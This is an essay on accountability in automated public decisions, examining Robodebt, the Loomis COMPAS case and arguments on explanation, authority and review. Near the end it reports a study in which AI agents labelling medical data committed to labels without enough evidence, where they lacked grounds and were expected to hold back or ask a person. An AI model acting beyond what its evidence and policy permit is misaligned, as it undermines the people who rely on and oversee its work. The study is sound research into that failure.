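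City & State (2026) reports that a review by the State Comptroller criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report, in March, listed a record number of tools. That is progress, but it doesn't show how many tools are missing. An auditor could look for missing tools by comparing the list with the city's payments to software suppliers.

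## Robodebt tested against the four conditions

Australia used the Robodebt scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 to claim back welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. It ran for that long even though a tribunal, an ombudsman and the government's own lawyers all had a chance to stop it. It is a good test of the four conditions because its method was simple, and because a court and a Royal Commission (a public inquiry that can demand evidence) later examined it in detail.

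### From a budget saving to a class action

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, developed the idea for Robodebt in 2014 under pressure to find savings. The department would compare the wages people had reported to it with the wages their employers had reported to the tax office, and recover any overpayment. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission learned of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them.

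During the class action, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for these debts. It promised to withdraw them and refund the money, and in 2021 it settled for a further A$112 million. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved a replacement on 23 June 2026 that provides A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the number of people registered for a share at about 125,000, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. Those who chose an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

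### Thirteen fortnights without wages

The benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight. Suppose a casual worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. For the next 13 fortnights she gets no shifts, claims a benefit and truthfully reports zero income. Because she is still formally employed, her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$13,000 over the whole year.

Robodebt's method, income averaging, divides the A$13,000 by 26 and assigns her A$500 in every fortnight. Suppose people can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

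| | Her real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each benefit fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
| Amount above the allowance | A$0 | A$400 |
| Reduction in that fortnight's benefit | A$0 | A$200 |
| Overpayment in 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$2,600 |

The department would therefore claim A$2,600 that she doesn't owe and add a 10% "recovery fee" of A$260. If her employer had recorded that the job ended halfway through the year, the same method would have produced no debt, because the department spread wages over the recorded period of employment.

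### Whether the calculation justified belief in a debt

People in different positions can have the same yearly total. Suppose another worker also earns A$13,000, but earns all of it during her 13 fortnights on benefit and reports none of it. If her benefit is at least A$450 a fortnight, she has been overpaid A$5,850 (13 × A$450). Averaging gives both workers a debt of A$2,600, which is wrong in both cases, and an official who knows only the yearly total can't tell which worker is honest.

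An average can be good evidence if something else shows that the person earned a steady wage. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) explains that officials seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and then usually with the recipient's agreement and other supporting information. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, adds that officers used to manually review the files with the largest discrepancies, often asking the recipient and the employer for details. A discrepancy justified such an inquiry, but under Robodebt the department raised a debt if the person didn't reply or if it found their explanation unsatisfactory.

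A failure to reply was weak evidence of an overpayment. In the department's 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond to its attempts to contact them, and there is no reason to think most of them were hiding wages.

The department also had evidence against its own method. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts its staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% of them differed. The averaged amount was therefore nearly always wrong, though some of the differences may have been small, and a wrong amount doesn't mean that the person owed nothing.

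The department publicly cited a more flattering figure, that about 80% of the initial letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy. When people didn't reply, the department raised a debt by averaging, and it apparently counted that debt among the 80%. It was checking its method against the method's own results, as Roxanne does when she checks her fuel gauge against its own readings.

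Some of the debts were real. About 202,000 members of the class action had debts that the department assessed from payslips, bank statements and other information they provided. The judge thought their claims were weak because these debts did not depend on averaging.

### What the letters explained

The department could have explained in one sentence that it spread a person's wages evenly over the year and assumed that she had earned the average in each fortnight. A casual worker who read that could have seen at once what was wrong. According to Kyrou, recipients instead got an income figure and had to provide details to contradict it. This could be difficult years later, when they might no longer have their payslips. In 2016 Parliament removed the six-year limit on recovering such debts.

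Some people never saw a letter. *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (Brumby-Rendell, 2019) sets out the case of Deanna Amato, who had received a student benefit for five fortnights in 2012. It argues her side but relies on a statement of facts that both parties had agreed on. In September 2017 the department wrote to an address she had left about three years earlier. Its next letter came back marked "return to sender", but the department kept writing to that address for a year. Officers telephoned three times and left two messages, and their notes contain no sign that they mentioned a debt.

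In March 2018 the department demanded A$3,215.38, including a penalty for not responding. That September it took A$1,709.87 from her tax refund, and she found out the following January. After she sued, the department obtained records from her employer and her bank, and told her that she owed A$1.48, which it had waived. It didn't tell her that the same review had found an underpayment of A$482.83 in another fortnight, which meant the department owed her money.

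### Who knew that the law did not allow it

A benefit payment became a debt only if the Social Security Act expressly made it one. How much someone like Amato could receive depended on her income in the relevant fortnight. The Act allowed averaging income in a few circumstances, but not as the sole basis for a debt like hers.

In December 2014, lawyers at a second department, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a minute mentioning that the proposal would need new legislation. According to the Attorney-General's Department, officials then removed the references to averaging. The version sent to a Cabinet committee that March included an assurance that the way the department assessed income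 or calculated overpayments would not change.

The Royal Commission concluded that one senior manager had set out to mislead Cabinet. It found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to make an obvious inquiry. Two officials who worked on the proposal had misread a section of the Act as permitting it. They had seen the other department's objections, but the commission could not conclude that they meant to mislead Cabinet. It also thought Marise Payne, the minister for human services, was entitled to rely on the assurance.

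In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and the judge preferred to assume a massive blunder rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, had far more evidence. The government gave it over 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Human involvement did not fix the legal defect. From early 2017 the department required a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging. But Brumby-Rendell quotes instructions that let officers treat the averaged figure as "suitable information" and did not let them treat a person's own reported income that way unless the department had already verified it. Deeming the decisions to be the department head's own would not have fixed the defect either, because she had no power to raise a debt based on an average alone.

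### Why 431 rulings did not stop the scheme

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for merits review. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. In one of the 431 decisions, made in March 2017, Professor Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He had asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and in its written submissions it did not answer two of his questions or consider whether averaging was lawful.

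The department's lawyers found no grounds for challenging the ruling, but the department went on averaging other people's incomes, reasoning that some tribunal members still accepted the method. The tribunal's first tier did not publish its decisions, while an appeal would have gone to the second tier, which usually did. The department did not mention Carney's ruling in later cases, although its duties as a litigant required it to. In May 2018 someone recommended against challenging another ruling because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted that she had never read the 2017 ruling.

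The tribunal questioned the use of averaging about once for every thousand people with an averaged debt. Its rulings could help the people who appealed, but not someone like Amato, who didn't know for months that she had a debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Federal Court's view that much of the hardship could have been avoided if the government had followed the tribunal's decisions or appealed to a court to settle the question.

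Amato's first internal review corrected a minor error but missed the main one. In February 2019 an officer noticed that her debt covered a fortnight for which she had received no payment, and reduced it by about A$420. The officer left the rest of the calculation unchanged, so the department still demanded A$2,754.82, including the penalty.

The Ombudsman, who could look at the whole scheme, investigated it in early 2017. The Royal Commission found that both departments acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office. It also found that Campbell had told staff to stop preparing legal advice on averaging, because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might discover the scheme was unlawful.

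A new tribunal has since replaced the old one. In March 2024 Kyrou, then head of the old tribunal, thought that action would have been taken against Robodebt by March 2017 if the bill creating the new tribunal had been law. The new tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions, and its president must inform ministers and agencies of systemic problems. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend a hearing, and a senior panel can give guidance that most members must consider in similar cases. Kyrou accepted that an agency could avoid a ruling from this panel by settling the case. The president's duty to report systemic problems is harder to get around because it covers patterns across many cases.

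### The government's response

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said that people affected should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain on their websites in plain language how the process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider having a body monitor and audit automated decision-making.

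In November 2023 the government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle. It has been slow to carry them out. In July 2026 iTnews reported that the Attorney-General was responsible for leading work on the framework. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report from November 2026, notes that public consultation had ended in January 2025 but there was still no date for a draft. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, had introduced her own bill in September, which would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain the grounds for them and guarantee a right to request review. The lower house was still considering it.

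### A simple rule and a learned model

Robodebt shows that a rule can be fully understandable and still be unjustified and unauthorised. Anyone could do the calculation by hand, but officials had legal advice against using it. The tribunal rulings show that a system can keep running after people win individual reviews, even when the reviewers have identified its central mistake.

Robodebt did not use machine learning, though people often mention it in warnings about AI, as the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, did in November 2026. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of rigid business rules that allowed only specific and defined actions. The case therefore provides no evidence about how often machine learning models make mistakes, whether they treat some groups worse than others, or whether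 explanations of their outputs are faithful.

Robodebt also doesn't show that a tribunal could find the fault in a more complicated system. Carney could reject averaging by comparing a simple calculation with the Act. If a model had estimated each person's fortnightly income from hundreds of inputs, he might have needed its error rates, and the department might never have measured them. The model might have been more accurate than dividing by 26, but the department would still have needed a law that allowed it to raise debts from estimates.

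## Whether one condition can hold without the others

Robodebt shows that some of the four conditions can hold without others, and other cases show this for the rest. The conditions give twelve claims of the form "if a decision is X, it must be Y", and one counterexample is enough to refute each claim. The counterexample can be invented as long as it could really happen, because each claim is that one condition cannot hold without another. But it must show that the decision itself is X and not Y. For example, a score that nobody can explain does not show that the decision based on it is unexplained.

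| If a decision is | must it be | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| justified | explained? | An official stops a payment on strong evidence, and the letter gives no reason |
| justified | authorised? | A computer correctly ends a benefit under a law that lets only officials do so |
| justified | reviewed? | A claimant who hid a job accepts the decision |
| explained | justified? | An agency truthfully admits that it stopped a payment because of a postcode |
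| explained | authorised? | Robodebt, if its letters had described income averaging |
| explained | reviewed? | A borrower receives the true reasons for a refusal and goes to another bank |
| authorised | justified? | An official with the power stops a payment because of the 27% flag alone |
| authorised | explained? | An English authority with no duty to give reasons gives none |
| authorised | reviewed? | A computer stops a payment under a valid statute, and nobody appeals |
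| reviewed | justified? | An internal reviewer sees the receipt for the furniture and still treats the £900 as wages |
| reviewed | explained? | A court examines a minister's decision although he gave no reasons, as in *Lonrho* |
| reviewed | authorised? | Deanna Amato's Robodebt debt, which an officer reduced but left in place |

All twelve claims fail. It might still be true that several conditions together guarantee another, but four further cases rule this out:

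- An official with the power stops payments because of a flag that is right 60% of the time, and truthfully tells claimants so. A court upholds the stops as rational. Only justification is missing, under the three-to-one ratio of harm to good.
- An official with the power ends a benefit because of payslips from an undeclared job, and a colleague rereads the file and agrees. The letter says only that the benefit has ended, so only explanation is missing.
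- A junior official ends a benefit because of the same payslips and explains this in the letter. An internal reviewer confirms the facts, but neither notices that the statute requires the minister to decide in person. Only authority is missing.
- The minister decides in person, on good evidence and with a clear letter, and the claimant does not appeal. Only review is missing.

### A sentence based partly on a secret score

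In Eric Loomis's case, two courts accepted a score that neither could explain. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges: trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to take them into account.

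Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's risk assessment tool. COMPAS compares information about a defendant with data about other people, and rates the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison, but the prosecutor cited them. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

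Northpointe treats COMPAS as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because he could not check whether the information behind his sentence was accurate. His expert witness testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge said that he had used the scores only to corroborate his findings and that he would have imposed the same sentence without them.

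Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in July 2016. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the vote was 7–0, and the developer of COMPAS had said he did not design it for sentencing. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers to 21 questions in his COMPAS report, such as how often police had arrested him, and could use other evidence to dispute the scores. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2017.

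The Wisconsin court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to determine the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone, and the scores may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. Reports containing the scores must also warn judges that:

- Northpointe has kept its method secret;
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
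- some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- it needs constant monitoring as populations change.

A judge with the power to sentence Loomis did so, and a higher court reviewed the sentence. The sentence was also explained. Wisconsin judges must explain their reasoning when they sentence, and failing to do so is an error. Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, added that a judge who considers a tool like COMPAS must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. The law therefore required an explanation of the sentence, but not of a score the judge had cited to support it.

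This is difficult to defend if the score made a difference. Loomis could have found out from the 21 answers that someone had recorded too many arrests, but not that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. A year later, a judge in Houston thought that teachers facing dismissal were entitled to more detail than Loomis received, although they had less to lose. If the score made no difference, Loomis did not need an explanation, but then the sentencing judge had little reason to mention it.

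The review also did not establish that the scores were good evidence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said it could not assess the research on COMPAS, and the studies it cited reached different conclusions. In 2007, researchers found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending among California's prisoners. In a second Californian study, in 2010, the scale for general reoffending met the conventional standard of accuracy, but the scale for violent reoffending did not. The judge in Loomis's case had received scores from both scales.

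### How the definitions affect the answer

Changing a definition could make several of the twelve claims true. If "justified" meant "justified to the claimant", a letter without reasons could not justify the stop, however strongly the payslips supported it, because justifying a decision to someone involves stating reasons. But the stated reasons might not be the real ones, so even a decision justified to her might not be explained.

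"Justified" can also describe either an outcome or the act of bringing it about. When a computer correctly ends a benefit that only officials may end, good reasons support the outcome. But the act may still be unjustified, because the computer's lack of legal power is a strong reason against letting it decide. If a decision had to satisfy every reason to count as justified, including reasons about who should decide, it would usually have to be authorised too.

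Lawyers may link authority to explanation in a similar way. An EU court can annul a decision because its reasons are inadequate, so an unexplained decision might not be authorised if "authorised" meant "legally valid", even though the institution had the power to decide. The French ruling goes further by denying an authority the power to let an algorithm decide alone if the authority cannot explain it. Even then, the authority only has to be able to explain the decision, and it may meet that condition before anyone has received an explanation.

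### Part, evidence and remedy

Suppose the agency stops a payment without telling the claimant who decided this or how. Someone who objects that its authority depends on explanation could mean three different things:

- Explanation is *part* of authority. If so, the agency had no authority to stop the payment.
- Explanation is *evidence* of authority. The agency may have had authority, but the claimant has no good grounds for believing it.
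- Explanation is needed for a *remedy*. If the agency had no authority, the claimant needs to know what happened before she can get the decision reversed.

An agency can have authority without having explained itself. This shows only that explanation is not part of authority. Without an explanation, people may still be unable to recognise or correct an abuse. Other pairs of conditions are similar. Review is not part of being justified, but a decision that survives a good review is more likely to be justified, and a claimant may need a review to reverse an unjustified one.

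### Lazar on authority and publicity

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that being able to explain power is part of having authority. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computational systems give some people power over others, meaning that they can shape others' prospects, options and attitudes without others being able to do the same to them.
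2. Unless something extremely important is at stake, such power is permissible only if the people who hold it respect proper limits and have a right to it, which they get when the community authorises them.
3. They meet these standards only if reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether they do.
4. The community can find this out only if the powerful are able to explain how they make decisions.
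5. So the powerful must be able to explain the systems they use.

By "authority" Lazar means a moral right to exercise power, not legal power.

The most controversial step is the claim that authority requires publicity. Citizens should be able to check on the people who govern them, but it doesn't follow that power they can't check on has no authority. Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which is worth little if people don't know what they are consenting to. He also imagines a town that secretly appoints a thousand special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them, and nobody keeps a record. One of them then orders a passer-by to pick up litter she didn't drop. He can't show that anyone appointed him, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority.

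The passer-by can reasonably ignore the constable, but perhaps only because she has no evidence of his authority. Suppose the computer had kept a log after all, and someone found it a month later. We would naturally say that the constables had been genuine all along, and for legal power this seems right. Lazar's view is more plausible for a moral right to give orders, since people have little reason to obey an order if they can't tell the person giving it from an impostor.

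Lazar also considers whether a good justification could replace an explanation, as Babic and colleagues later suggested for opaque models. He thinks not, because good reasons for a decision don't show how the powerful reached it or whether they were entitled to make it. He accepts that patients would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. But medicine has trials to measure results and doctors who usually want what is good for their patients, and a welfare agency may have no equivalent of either.

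Even if the argument succeeds, it does not restore any of the twelve claims. Lazar requires explanations to be available, but not to accompany every decision, and in many cases an explanation of the whole system is enough. He thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, whose representatives could receive them in private if publication would help people cheat. He also says that someone facing an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and reasons for it, but an agency could apparently satisfy him by sending the claimant a letter without reasons and giving her the reasons when she asked.

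### Vredenburgh on informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from what individuals need. She argues that:

1. People have a strong interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which includes being able to influence an institution's rules, adapt to them and contest mistakes.
2. Institutions with power over people who can't avoid them are fair and legitimate only if those people can do this.
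3. Opaque decisions threaten this ability.
4. Explanations are necessary to protect it.
5. Institutions can provide them at a tolerable cost.
6. So people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

Her model of an unfair institution is the court in Kafka's *The Trial*. Josef K. never learns what he is accused of, so he could not have avoided doing it and cannot defend himself.

One objection to requiring explanations is that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which may be easier to provide. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and employers rejected him after personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the worst result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint even though nobody had explained the rejections. Vredenburgh replies that an applicant whose father was not a lawyer would probably not have complained.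 Most people can't tell whether a criterion is objectionable unless someone tells them why the employer thinks it matters for the job.

A simple explanation may not help, but a detailed one may be too expensive to write or too hard to understand. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions explain their rules in general terms, give the reasons for them, and provide free expert help in using the explanations. Caseworkers once gave such help in Indiana's welfare system. After the state began to automate eligibility decisions, people who received a notice about "failure to cooperate" had nobody to ask which document or signature was missing.

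The experts would have to do much of the work. The claimant may know that undeclared income can end a benefit without realising that the agency has doubts about the £900. Unless someone tells her, she won't know to look for the receipt. Vredenburgh thinks knowing the general rule is often enough, and gives the example of Robodebt, where people could correct their debts once they knew about income averaging. But the mistake in Robodebt was in the rule, and when the agency has a fact wrong instead, the person needs to know which fact.

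Vredenburgh observes that people can't use an explanation to overturn a decision without an appeals process, and that an appeals process achieves nothing if people don't know whether to appeal. An unexplained decision may still be right, but the person affected has little protection if it is wrong. Explanations are useful even when every decision is right, because people need to know the rules to plan.

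### Dyzenhaus and the culture of justification

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus connects all four conditions. He developed an idea of Etienne Mureinik, a South African lawyer who wrote in 1994, as apartheid ended, that his country should move from a culture of authority to a *culture of justification*. In such a culture, people accept a government's decisions because of the case it makes for them, not because they fear its power. In outline, Dyzenhaus's argument is that:

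1. Under the rule of law, people are citizens who can demand an account of how officials use public power.
2. Officials can meet this demand only by offering adequate reasons to the people they affect.
3. So their authority depends on their ability to justify what they do.
4. Courts or other independent bodies must be able to test the reasons, because officials could otherwise offer bad ones without consequence.

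Legal power does not generally depend on justification, although the Supreme Court of Canada adopted the phrase "culture of justification" in *Vavilov*. English common law allows many authorities to decide without giving reasons, and the Commission in *Chenery* kept its power after the US Supreme Court had rejected its reasons. Dyzenhaus's argument is therefore more convincing as an account of what should give officials authority than of when they have legal power.

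It also leaves some room for a decision to be justified without being explained. Dyzenhaus has said that judges should pay respectful attention to the reasons officials gave and to those they could have given. A court that did so might uphold a decision for a reason that nobody had stated. *Vavilov* mostly ruled this out by stopping judges from replacing an official's flawed reasons with better ones of their own.

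### Taylor's objections to a right to explanation

These arguments lose much of their practical value if automated systems can't provide the explanations they require. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that they often can't. She assumes that people can at least partly explain a decision by identifying something that made a difference to it. If a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history, the missing history made a difference. But the applicant may also want to know why loan history matters. It could be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it could matter only because it correlates with wealth, which would be less fair. To tell her which, someone has to give the reason for using it.

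Taylor raises three problems:

- In complex systems, it may be impossible to identify reliably what made the difference.
- A system has no reasons of its own, so it makes as little sense to ask for them as to blame a tree for dropping a branch on a car.
- A right to explanation would require far more openness from banks, employers and agencies than people ever demanded of bank managers.

She suggests judging systems by their outcomes instead. For example, if a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to warrant a response, however it works internally.

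It can be hard to find what made a difference, but how hard varies from case to case. Rerunning the claimant's record without the deposit could be enough to help her, even if nobody understands the rest of the model. She can also ask for the reasons of the people who designed the system. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect its owner's reasons, but points out that owners usually keep these hidden too. A law can require owners to disclose their reasons, even though it can't make a complex model simple.

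Judging outcomes also does little for an individual, since an audit may never identify the mistake in that person's case. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect people's control over their own lives, which is one purpose of giving them explanations. Her argument about burden is stronger, though she does not consider the scale of the change an objection in itself. If some systems can't be explained at a reasonable cost, people who agree with Lazar can conclude that agencies should not use those systems for important decisions.

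### Experiments on the separate conditions

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) also tested whether people respond to some of these conditions separately. They showed 267 people descriptions of a fictional process for approving holiday or home loans. Some descriptions included explanations, some a human who could correct the system's mistakes, and some a right to contest the decision. Participants rated the fairness of the information, the procedure and the process overall.

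Explanations raised people's ratings of how fair the information was, and a right to contest raised their ratings of how fair the procedure was. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight or the purpose of the loan affected either rating, though a further analysis suggested that oversight may make a process seem less consistent and more biased. Both ratings predicted how fair people found the process overall, but there was no sign that either mattered more when the other was high. The last result is a little surprising if explanations are of limited use without an appeal. But nobody in the experiment had to contest a decision, and people can find a process fair even when its decisions are wrong.

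Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) argue in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that explanations meant to help people contest decisions should also cover why an organisation developed and used the system. Yurrita and other researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. The interviewees asked for help understanding and contesting decisions, and wanted to know who was responsible. Vredenburgh's case for free experts addresses similar needs.

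An explanation may not help people judge whether an output is right. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied explanations that list the features behind an AI system's recommendation. These explanations influenced how fair people thought the system was, which was related to how often they followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not enable people to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

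*Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether an AI agent's label is correct from whether the agent had enough evidence to apply it. The agents labelled the contents of two sets of medical data on schizophrenia so that researchers could combine them. One column, for instance, recorded each person's diagnosis as 0 or 1, but nothing showed which number meant schizophrenia. An agent could guess correctly when it should have held back or asked a person because it lacked evidence. The researchers therefore scored the agents' labels and actions separately, in 230 cases.

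Each case came with an earlier proposal for the agent to check, which the researchers either showed or hid. One model, Gemma 4, chose labels that matched the reference answers about as often with the proposal shown (87%) as with it hidden (86%), but its actions matched about twice as often with the proposal shown (83%, compared with 41%). Part of this increase may come from the test's design, since an agent can't reject a proposal it can't see. The other model, Qwen3, chose better labels when it saw the proposal, but its rate of commitments unsupported by the evidence rose from 20% to 35%.

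In this study, "authorised" means that the evidence and the researchers' policy permit an action, which is closer to being justified in acting than to having legal power. The researchers derived the reference answers from their own rules and ran each model only once per condition, so the percentages may not apply to other systems. But the study shows why accuracy is not enough. In one dataset, a safety check stopped Gemma 4 from applying its diagnosis label because there was not enough evidence, although the label matched the one in use for all 157 people.

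Conversely, someone can have the authority to approve a decision but not the grounds for it. In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Richard Hill (2026) describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it and a manager who turns the summary into a briefing. Each does a competent job, but important doubts are lost, and the executive who approves the proposal never hears about them. Hill's argument is theoretical and untested, but it fits the fraud system well. The head of the agency might approve the system because of its 95% accuracy if a summary left out the 27%. Making the model easier to explain would not restore the missing figure. An opaque model could be the safer choice if its error rates and limitations reached the person approving it.
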